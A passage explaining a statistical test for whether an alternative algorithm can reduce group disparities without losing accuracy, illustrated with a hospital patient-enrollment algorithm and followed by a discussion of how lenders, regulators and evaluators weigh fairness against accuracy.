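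They applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to enroll patients in a program for people with complex health needs. The data covered 48,784 patients, of whom 5,582 were Black and the rest white. The algorithm enrolled the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores, and the alternatives had to enroll the same share. "Accuracy" here meant the average number of chronic illnesses that enrolled patients had in the following year, since the program should go to the sickest. The gap was the difference between the Black and white averages. These are the results from the first of seven splits:

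| | Hospital's algorithm | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.33 | 7.44 |
| Illnesses per enrolled white patient | 5.14 | 7.35 |
| Gap | 1.19 | 0.09 |

Under the hospital's algorithm, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get into the program. The alternative nearly removed this difference and selected sicker patients from both groups. The median p-value over the seven splits was 0.0001. The data supported reducing the gap by up to 64% without losing any accuracy, or raising accuracy by up to 9% for both groups without widening the gap.

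The result depends on what the hospital is trying to predict. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by healthcare costs instead of illnesses, the test did not establish an improvement. An improvement may still be possible, because there may have been too little data to detect it or the search may have missed a better algorithm. The result also applies only to the population the data came from, so a hospital elsewhere would need to repeat the test on its own patients.

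An improvement on both measures is better for anyone whose overall value rises with accuracy and never falls with fairness. This includes the lender and the regulator in most cases, because they still value the gain in accuracy when they ignore the gap. The lender is indifferent only if it places no value on accuracy either, for instance because both algorithms are below the floor and it will deploy neither. Ties are more common if the analyst relaxes the test to accept an alternative that is fairer but only equally accurate. The lender is then indifferent whenever both algorithms are below the floor, and the regulator is indifferent whenever both are above the threshold at which it stops counting the gap.

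An evaluator can disagree with the test if the test tolerates a small loss of accuracy. For example, an alternative algorithm that halves the gap but lowers accuracy from 81% to 79% would pass a version of the test that allows a 3% loss, but a lender that requires at least 80% accuracy would reject it.

If P, Q and R are the only options, the test cannot determine which is best, because none of them is better than another on both measures. The evaluator still has to decide how much fairness is worth at each level of accuracy.
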